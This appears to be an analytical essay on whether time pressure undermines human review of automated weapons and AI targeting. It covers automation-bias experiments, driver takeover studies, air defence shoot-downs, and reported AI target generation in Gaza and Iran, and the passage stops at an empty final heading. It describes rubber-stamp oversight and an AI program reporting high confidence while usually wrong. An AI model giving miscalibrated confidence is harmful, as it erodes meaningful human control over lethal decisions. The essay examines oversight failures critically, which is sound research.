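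When the robot disagreed, volunteers changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In the first experiment, 72% of their initial answers were right, but only 54% of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Volunteers who changed their answer had been less confident beforehand than those who kept it.

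The experiment limited how long volunteers saw the image, not how long they could take to decide. It suggests that people who see evidence only briefly are easy to sway later. The volunteers couldn't look at the image again, so extra time only let them think harder about a shaky memory. Whether they were biased is debatable. They rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and following it would have been reasonable if it had been right more than about 70% of the time. But they had no evidence that it was. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and nobody told them whether their answers or the robot's were correct.

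People may resist machine advice more when it is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the robot's advice blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers, because people can defer without noticing or admitting it. Targeting systems also tend to present their advice as fact, for example, that someone is an enemy, and a person who accepts the fact may feel that the moral question is settled.

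### Adults in nine countries, and West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time.

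People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. The harder rounds had a shorter deadline, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to defer to it, with an estimated 25% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 20% among those with the least background and 16% among those with the most.

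In May 2025, a group of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. Many of those trials involved correct advice, which couldn't mislead anyone. The estimates for trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

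Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but there are other possible explanations. The cadets were right in 77% of their untimed practice rounds and the public in 52%. The public's score was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The gap remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar, and they earned a small amount of course credit for it.

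The cadets paid attention to how good the advice was likely to be. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they learned that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when it was still in testing and training. Comparable members of the public barely distinguished between the two. The difference is encouraging for training, but both groups had the same time limits, so it doesn't show that training protects people from the effects of a deadline.

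The paper's other main result is that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% probably greatly overstates how often people rejected good advice, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. The number of trials matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure probably includes people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch.

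### Understanding the situation

A reviewer can press a key well before understanding what is going on. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. In the standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, it has three levels, which Louw et al. summarise as perceiving, comprehending and predicting events. An air-defence operator might perceive a track's speed and height, comprehend that it is following a route friendly aircraft use to return home, and predict that it will soon turn towards their base. Each level builds on the one below, so an operator who has only had time to read the speed and height can't yet predict what the track will do.

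Much of the evidence on how long people need to take over from a machine comes from drivers. A conditionally automated car drives itself while the driver reads or writes emails, and alerts the driver to take over in situations it can't handle. Early studies recommended three to five seconds of warning. According to *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021), those figures came from expert drivers who were just waiting to take over, and drivers need more time after taking the wheel to perceive everything relevant.

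The usual measure leaves out this extra time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the field, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. By that definition, a driver who brakes after two seconds has a takeover time of two seconds, even if they don't yet know what is in the next lane.

Other studies try to measure awareness or the quality of the takeover. *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over* describes a simulator study by Vlakveld and colleagues at SWOV, a Dutch road-safety institute. Fifty drivers played a game on a tablet until the car signalled them to take over, and the researchers tracked where they looked. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises three studies that varied the warning time. Lu, Happee and de Winter report that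 drivers who have been looking elsewhere need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. The table lists these findings in order of time.

| Time | Finding |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Fastest reactions |
| 4 seconds | Drivers looked at 29% of the hidden hazards |
| 6 seconds | Drivers looked at 47% of the hidden hazards; best overall reactions in another study |
| 7 seconds | Safest and least demanding reactions; distracted drivers regain awareness |
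| 16 to 30 seconds | Best situation awareness |

Drivers given three seconds, the shortest time, reacted fastest but not most safely. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* also found that shorter warnings produced quicker reactions and rougher, poorer takeovers. A log that records only how quickly an officer responded to an alert could therefore make the most rushed decisions look like the best ones.

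Drivers also vary widely in how long they need to take over from an automated car. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes a study in which Eriksson and Stanton watched 26 people do this at a simulated 70 mph. When nothing urgent was happening, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to EE World Online, and drivers busy with another task took longer. A time limit based on the average would be too short for many drivers.

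*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US policy group ARI, concludes from the driver studies that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that the gains diminish after about seven. ARI uses this to argue for a five-second minimum before some lethal attacks. Three seconds is reasonable as a rough guide, but seven is doubtful, since one of the studies found the best awareness at 16 to 30 seconds. The time needed also depends on whether the person has to steer, notice a hidden hazard or understand the whole scene.

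It is unclear how well these times apply to weapons. A weapons operator who has been watching the screen starts out knowing more about the situation than a driver who has been playing a game. But drivers can see the road through the windscreen and have usually practised for years. Seven seconds might be enough to look around a familiar scene. However, an analyst who has to decide whether a building contains fighters may need evidence that isn't on the screen, and couldn't telephone a colleague for it in that time.

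### What experience changes

Experience should shorten the time a person needs, because someone who has seen a pattern hundreds of times can recognise it without working it out step by step. The early driver studies fit this, but their experts were also waiting for the request, so it is hard to know how much their skill helped.

One very experienced participant in Boussemart and colleagues' experiment was a US Air Force officer who was used to designing flight plans with a computer. He considered the automatic missile plan good enough and changed his approach little when the new orders arrived. The technically minded students who insisted on finding the best plan by hand seemed to suffer most. The participant with the best score under pressure trusted the algorithm and improved its plan by changing the assignments of a pair of missiles, which is an efficient use of 90 seconds if the automatic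 plan is sound.

The officer's experience made him quick to accept the machine's plan, which would be dangerous if the plan were wrong. Accepting a machine's work quickly is a different skill from quickly finding faults in it. Experience can also make people less receptive to machine advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite medical studies in which less experienced clinicians trusted AI more than experienced ones did, and research suggesting that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer. An expert could therefore catch a machine's mistakes but also miss its correct warnings.

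Practising the response to a familiar threat may also make people react faster to anything that looks like that threat, such as the Tornado jet that the Patriot crew mistook for a missile.

### From the laboratory to real operations

Nobody in these experiments was in danger. Holbrook and colleagues reminded volunteers that mistakes could kill children, and people did seem reluctant to fire, but the researchers accept that the task wasn't particularly stressful. Fear might make people stick to a machine's answer, or it might make them more alert. A puzzle also can't reproduce the pressure on a crew who may die if they hold fire.

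Most volunteers also worked alone, for minutes rather than months. Members of a real team can share the checking, but each may assume that someone else has done it. Cummings warns that people working in groups often feel less responsible for a task and may treat the computer as another member of the group. She also cites a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which volunteers who had to justify their decisions in a flight simulator made fewer automation errors and performed better overall. Military and police organisations hold people accountable, so their staff might do better than anonymous volunteers. But accountability could also backfire, since Amoroso and colleagues describe an incentive to go along with the machine.

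Swaroop and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure amplifies implicit racial bias, which is a further problem for police decisions. Volunteers in their experiment treated aliens, and those in Horowitz and Kahn's identified aircraft, so neither experiment could test whether race affects how people respond to advice. An officer with a few seconds to act on a face recognition alert might trust it more if it matches a stereotype. A deadline could then make the officer more likely to follow the machine's errors about some people than about others.

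The laboratory machines also made far more mistakes than most organisations would tolerate. The alien AI failed to recommend the best medicine about 40% of the time, and Holbrook and colleagues' robot was no better than chance. People who see errors that often can become suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Experiments with unreliable advice may therefore overestimate how many of a good machine's rare errors people would catch.

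Directly testing how people review a machine that is rarely wrong would take a very large experiment. Holbrook and colleagues' 423 online volunteers made about 5,000 identifications. If their robot had been wrong only once in 1,000 times, the experiment would have contained about five errors, and nearly all the volunteers would have finished without seeing one. An analyst using such a machine at work would approve, on average, about 1,000 correct recommendations between errors.

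## Investigations of wrong shoot-downs by air defence crews

Air defence crews have used fast, partly automatic weapons in combat since the 1980s. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can sometimes compare the crew's memories with recordings of what the system displayed, and then ask how much of the mistake came from a lack of time.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and controls the ship's missiles. While the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The approximate timeline below comes from the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing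 of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which combined the ship's data tapes with testimony.

| Time after detection | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | In the ship's control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | Climbing after take-off | The ship is already firing at gunboats |
| 3 min | 34 | 6,200 ft | An operator reports a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters use |
| 4 min | 28 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the aircraft may be commercial |
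| 5 min | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 6 min 40 s | 15 | 11,000 ft | An operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 7 min 5 s | 10 to 12 | Over 12,000 ft | The captain decides to fire |

The crew had seven minutes, but the captain had only about three minutes and 40 seconds from when he first heard of the aircraft. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the captain really made his decision in the last minute. The captain decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending. That was still long enough for the most important check, since reading an altitude off a console takes a second or two. But he was concentrating on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

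The aircraft climbed the whole time, and Aegis recorded this correctly. The captain's air defence adviser could have seen the climb on his console. Instead he passed on his colleagues' report of a descent because, he said, "I had no reason to doubt them." The crew deferred to one another and ignored a machine that was right, so this was not a case of automation bias. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

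It is still unclear why the operator reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. He may also have read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and colleagues may have mistaken it for altitude. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, points to another source of confusion, which is that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and the old number then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The official investigators, however, found no sign that another aircraft had shared the airliner's new number.

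The mistaken F-14 label came partly from awkward equipment. To read an aircraft's identification code, the operator had to move a marker by hand to follow it. He left the marker over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Aegis itself recorded only the code that the airliner was sending.

The displays made other mistakes easier. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show changes in altitude. They also drew the airliner's 20-nautical-mile-wide corridor as a single line, and the captain found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off centre. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He doubted that the right altitude would have changed the captain's mind, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could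 still have attacked, but Crist thought the false report might have been pivotal. The defence secretary promised modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Without the tapes, the crew's version might have gone uncorrected. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe at first announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual corridor. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Investigators traced one of these memories to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the aircraft was falling into the sea.

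A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged the aircraft no threat based on its course, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and what earlier flights had done. This suggests the available evidence was good enough for the right decision. But the Sides wasn't in a gun battle, and the aircraft wasn't heading for it.

### Two friendly aircraft that Patriot classified as missiles

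The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had a different problem, because their system had misclassified the aircraft. According to ARI, the crew who fired at the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry's figure of about a minute is more reliable because the board examined the evidence first-hand.

The crew might have made better use of that minute if they could have tried a second identification signal. Coalition aircraft could reply to an encrypted signal or an unencrypted one. The Ministry of Defence reported that the battery's encrypted equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted signal. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure on the Tornado might have prevented both replies. The crew's training had also focused on recognising threats in general and neglected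 false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. In its public summary, the board doesn't say how long the crew had to decide. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy battery.

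The board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units shared too little information. It also criticised how the Army operated Patriot. The system ran largely automatically and crews learned to trust it, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but they faced only nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. If, for illustration, Patriot had misclassified one flight in 4,100 as a missile, it would have raised ten false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew who believed every alarm would have been wrong more than half the time. The board recommended giving operators more control.

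The wrong labels also created the time pressure. Patriot had no general air defence role in this war, so a crew that saw an unidentified aircraft would normally have had no reason to attack it. Once the computer classified the aircraft as a missile, the crew had a reason to fire and a limited time to decide.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for years, gives more weight to what the Army did beforehand. According to Bode and Watts, who draw heavily on his work, the Army became so confident in Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War that it cut training and used less experienced crews. It also knew that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but kept promising a technical fix instead of warning operators. Operators who don't know about a weakness are unlikely to use their limited time to check for it.

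Hawley also writes that after the shoot-downs, commanders required crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before they fired. In his view this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. Crews got slightly longer training, but it was much the same kind.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 over Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that air defence units were on their highest alert, "where you should just press a button", and that the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

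According to the Iranian account relayed by Bode and Watts, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and requested authorisation to fire, but the request didn't get through because of either jamming or heavy radio traffic. That left the operator about ten seconds to decide. The weapon, a Russian-made Tor-M1, has a short-range radar and often works without a link to the wider air defence network, so the crew probably knew little about what else was flying.

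Ten seconds is very little time to contact a commander, let alone to try again. But as with Patriot, the crew needed to decide that quickly only if they had identified the aircraft correctly. One expert argued that its speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have been enough to identify it.

These details come mainly from Iran, which shot down the airliner and whose civil aviation chief had at first called a missile strike scientifically impossible. It is also uncertain whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them. If they are right, the crew misidentified the airliner, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

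### How much was down to time

| | Time to decide | What the system indicated | Missing or failed check | Why the crew expected an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 3 min 40 s for the captain | Correct altitude; a military code, probably from another aircraft | Nobody confirmed the altitude; the airliner didn't answer warnings | A gun battle and warnings about the holiday weekend |
| Tornado | About 1 min | A missile (wrong) | No friendly reply; poor link to headquarters | They were watching for Iraqi missiles |
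| F/A-18 | Not published | A missile (wrong) | Poor identification equipment and data sharing across the campaign | They were defending against Iraqi missiles |
| Flight 752 | About 10 s | Unclear | No contact with commanders | Repeated warnings of cruise missiles |

More time alone would probably have saved the Tornado, since its flight path was about to change. It might have saved flight 752 if the crew had used it to reach a commander. The case for blaming time pressure is weakest for the Vincennes. Extra minutes would have helped only if someone had looked at the altitude or followed up the suggestion that the aircraft was commercial, which the captain had acknowledged by raising his hand. But he could not wait for proof, because at its speed the aircraft would have been over the ship in about a minute and a half.

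Expecting an attack made the crews read ambiguous evidence as hostile. The Vincennes crew took the airliner's silence as evidence of a threat, but the investigators thought its pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency. The Tornado was silent because its equipment had failed. A hostile pilot would have been silent too, so silence was poor evidence in both cases, and asking again would not have improved it much. Crews need a check that gives different results for friends and enemies. The crew who shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 may have had no such check, since they apparently fired from a launch vehicle operating without its usual radar and command vehicles.

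Similar problems were still causing accidents in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile from Yemen's Houthi movement, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of mistakes that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training and poor cohesion in the carrier group. It also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues speaking up firmly when they think something is wrong, which takes only seconds but has to be practised beforehand.

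### A study of 28 air defence systems

Bode and Watts examined whether these accidents were part of a wider trend. They catalogued 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states, from short-range ship defences to ballistic missile interceptors, and traced how upgrades had added automatic functions to each. Where they could, they recorded how fast the system responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much is left for a person to do. They also studied the accidents involving Aegis, Patriot, the Tor and the Buk, the system that shot down flight 17.

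Many of the short-range systems respond in about six seconds. Russia's longer-range S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts conclude that automation has gradually moved operators from active control to passive supervision. The remaining job is small but very hard, because operators must notice the machine's errors in engagements they no longer run. Bode and Watts argue that states have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding that it should be.

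The study is better evidence about the systems than about their crews. Bode and Watts worked from public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and did not watch anyone operate the systems. They acknowledge that rules of engagement, which are often secret, may stop crews from using the automatic functions, and they call their catalogue entries indicative. They also chose their case studies from among the best-known failures. At one point they wrongly write that the Vincennes's system correctly showed the airliner descending, when it had shown the plane climbing.

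Response time is also an awkward measure of human control. A six-second response gives a supervisor very little time to object in automatic mode, but in manual mode a faster system can leave the crew more time to decide, because its reaction and their decision must fit in the same window. Upgrades can also improve the crew's checks. The makers of Crotale, one of the 28 systems, added an infrared camera that lets operators see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The catalogue therefore supports the claim that the human role is shrinking mainly for weapons in automatic mode, and it can't show how often crews use that mode.

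### The decisions that nobody investigates

Inquiries into wrong shoot-downs start with a failure, so they can't show how often human review works. If Patriot had labelled 100 friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003 and crews had held fire on 98, human review would have caught 98% of the errors. If Patriot had mislabelled only four and crews had held fire on two, review would have caught half. Investigators would have had the same two shoot-downs to study either way. A reporter who accompanied Patriot batteries, quoted by Bode and Watts, described false missile tracks and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles. Crews presumably held fire on some of these, but the Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't include a count of those cases.

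When a crew is right to hold fire, the decision rarely leaves much of a record. The captain of the Sides judged flight 655 harmless, but the public knows this only because the Vincennes shot the aircraft down. Wrongly holding fire can be as conspicuous as a mistaken attack. In May 1987, the frigate USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to fire first, and the investigators listed the Stark incident among the influences on the Vincennes's captain. An inquiry into only one of the two incidents would tend to favour firing sooner if it studied the Stark and waiting if it studied the Vincennes.

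Armed forces count successful intercepts, but not always reliably. Official figures for the 1991 Gulf War credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put its success rate below 9%, according to Bode and Watts. For 2003, the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success against nine missiles.

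Failures can also be hard to classify. In March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested another Patriot case, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If so, the mistake may have had little to do with a ground crew supervising an automatic system.

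The choice of denominator also changes the error rate. The two friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, a rate the US Army called unacceptable, but only about one in 20,000 coalition flights. Neither figure measures what the crews contributed, which depends on how many friendly aircraft and real missiles Patriot would have hit without them.

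## Reports from AI-assisted bombing campaigns in Gaza and Iran

An air defence crew has to decide before the aircraft or missile arrives, but people reviewing a list of buildings to bomb could usually take hours, because buildings don't move. In Gaza and Iran, reviewers appear to have run short of time because their commanders wanted so many targets so quickly. The evidence for this is thinner than for the air defence accidents. For Gaza it is mainly anonymous interviews, and by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had still not published its investigation of the deadliest known American strike in Iran.

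### The Gospel and Lavender

In 2023 and 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call investigated the software that the Israeli military used to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The software included the Gospel, which mainly recommends buildings, and Lavender, which marks individual people as suspected militants. According to sources quoted by Amoroso and colleagues, who draw on these investigations, automation raised the targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, which would be a 730-fold increase over a full year. Some of the rise probably had nothing to do with the software, because armies put much more effort into finding targets during a war.

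The reviewers then became the bottleneck. One source compared the work to a factory and complained of having no time to examine targets in depth. Superiors had also changed how they assessed the staff: "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." Under that rule, a reviewer gets no credit for spending an hour discovering that a target is wrong. Amoroso and colleagues add that people tend to copy the attitudes of their superiors, so a habit of easy approval can spread without anyone ordering it.

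One source who used Lavender reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. Lavender was reportedly wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people who had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

Checking that someone is male is a very weak test of whether he is a militant. Suppose Lavender wrongly marks 100 people, ten of them women. The check removes the ten women and passes the 90 men. A reviewer who spent an hour confirming that each of the 90 was male would still approve them all. More time would help only if the army also asked for a different check and supplied the evidence for it.

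The figure of 100 targets a day doesn't explain the 20-second reviews either. At that speed, one person would review 100 targets in 33 minutes. Ten analysts working eight-hour shifts could spend 48 minutes on each. Lavender's list of people may have been far longer than the Gospel's list of buildings, or the team may have been very small. Reviewers may also have hurried because their superiors rewarded output, or because they saw no point in looking longer. In that case, hiring more analysts would have increased the number of approvals without improving the checks.

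The 10% is also hard to interpret because a broader definition of "militant" gives a lower error rate for the same list. To arrive at any rate, someone must have compared a batch of Lavender's results with a slower and more careful check, so the army presumably had a better check available. Amoroso and colleagues argue that by using the system anyway, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it was not allowed to attack. Lists drawn up by hand contain errors too, but defending Lavender on that ground requires a figure for their error rate. Even if that figure were also 10%, ten times as many targets would still mean ten times as many mistakes.

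The Israeli military rejected the reports in April 2024, denying that it uses AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. This conflicts with the sources' account of what Lavender does, but less with their account of how quickly targets were reviewed, because an analyst could examine a target independently in 20 seconds.

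Readers can't check what posts the anonymous sources held, how many targets they handled, or whether colleagues on other shifts worked the same way. "About 20 seconds" is one person's estimate from memory, and someone who has turned against a campaign may remember its worst days most clearly. But the sources were describing their own part in the bombing, so they had little reason to exaggerate how careless they had been. Amoroso and colleagues call the use of the systems "alleged" but still base their argument on it, which is reasonable because they are arguing about what induced time scarcity can do to reviewers. The reports are weak evidence of how long reviewers spent on the average target in Gaza, and only time-stamped records of the approvals would show that.

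### What Maven did in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The main American targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack and which munitions to use.

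Air Force Times adds that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The draft saves a lawyer time, but the reviewer starts by reading reasons in favour of the strike. Looking for reasons against it takes time that the draft was meant to save.

The US military has used Maven in targeting since at least 2019, when it helped in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Articles about the Iran war often repeat that Maven recognises objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and about 30% of the time in snow or other bad conditions. Those figures come from early tests, which Bloomberg published in 2024, and can't be used to judge the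 version that the military used in 2026.

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Analysts who saved their time for low-confidence cases would have missed its mistakes, because its wrong answers had confidence ratings as high as its right ones.

### One target every 173 seconds

On 5 March, Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. Just Security describes the first day's total as ten times what the military could process before Maven. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day, so many of the 1,000 targets would have come from other sources, such as lists planners had drawn up before the war.

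The most formal figure comes from a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in June 2026, in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Just Security, which quotes the declaration, he said that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". He is a better source than an anonymous official because he is named and can be punished for lying. But he was describing what the software had helped the military do, and in the quoted passage he doesn't mention how anyone reviewed the targets.

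There are 345,600 seconds in 96 hours, so 2,000 targets work out at one every 173 seconds. It is tempting to read this as the time each target received, but it is only the rate at which targets left the system. A car factory that finishes a car every minute doesn't build each car in a minute. The staff time per target is 173 seconds multiplied by the number of people reviewing at once:

| People reviewing at any moment | Staff time per target |
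|---|---|
| 1 | 2 min 53 s |
| 10 | 29 min |
| 50 | 2 h 24 min |
| 200 | 9 h 36 min |

The pace was twice as fast in the first 24 hours, at one target every 86 seconds, so the times for that day would be half as long. The US military has not published the number of reviewers. The closest figure comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. He told senators that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people were involved in limiting the risk to civilians, according to the transcript published with *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Kelly's office. If 50 to 200 of them had been reviewing targets at every moment, each target could have received hours of work. But Cooper didn't say they were, and they may have spent most of their day on other parts of that work.

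Reviewers could also have started before the war. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day for three weeks have 3,360 hours between them, or about an hour and 40 minutes for each of 2,000 fixed targets. They couldn't do this for a mobile missile launcher first spotted on the second day of the war. The average could therefore include both military bases that planners had studied for weeks and launchers that somebody approved in a minute or two.

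If 200 analysts prepare the targets and a single commander approves them all, the analysts have hours for each target, but the commander has at most 173 seconds, or 86 if he works 12 hours a day. He could approve targets in groups or delegate the routine ones. Otherwise, his approval mainly reflects his trust in the analysts.

The tenfold increase is more informative than the 173 seconds because it compares the new pace with the old one. If the staff stayed the same size and did no work in advance, each target got a tenth of the time. Whether that harmed the review depends on which work the software took over. Suppose each target used to take an hour: 50 minutes to gather information and ten to judge it. If software cuts the gathering to one minute, the same staff can handle more than five times as many targets and still spend ten minutes judging each. To handle ten times as many, they must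 finish each in six minutes, which leaves only five for judgement. Faster software therefore need not shorten the time for judgement unless commanders ask for more targets than the saved time can cover.

NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he didn't have enough detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, and that he wasn't looking for that detail.

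### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

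The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. CENTCOM took the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the building as part of the base. A letter from 25 senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), describes press reports of earlier chances to correct the record. More details appear in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting from September.

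| When | Chance to catch the mistake | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A new wall separated the school from the base | The database entry stayed the same |
| 2018 | Commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch | The database entry stayed the same |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed | The analyst recorded it in a system with no connection to the targeting database |
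| Later years | Analysts reviewed the site several more times | Nobody updated the database |
| Before the strike | Warnings that intelligence on targets was badly out of date | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Before the strike | Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information | They relied on a check that may not have existed |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources told Cohen that the databases did contain warnings, and that commanders ignored them for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says those alerts were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. But the September account describes staff who relied on Maven to find such problems, and Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data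 or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

Both accounts could be true of different people. Commanders might have seen a general warning about the age of the data, while staff below them assumed that the software would flag anything seriously wrong at a particular site. Commanders who dismiss a warning need more time, or less freedom to ignore it, but more time won't help staff who believe that the software has already done the check, because they won't do it themselves.

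### What investigators have found so far

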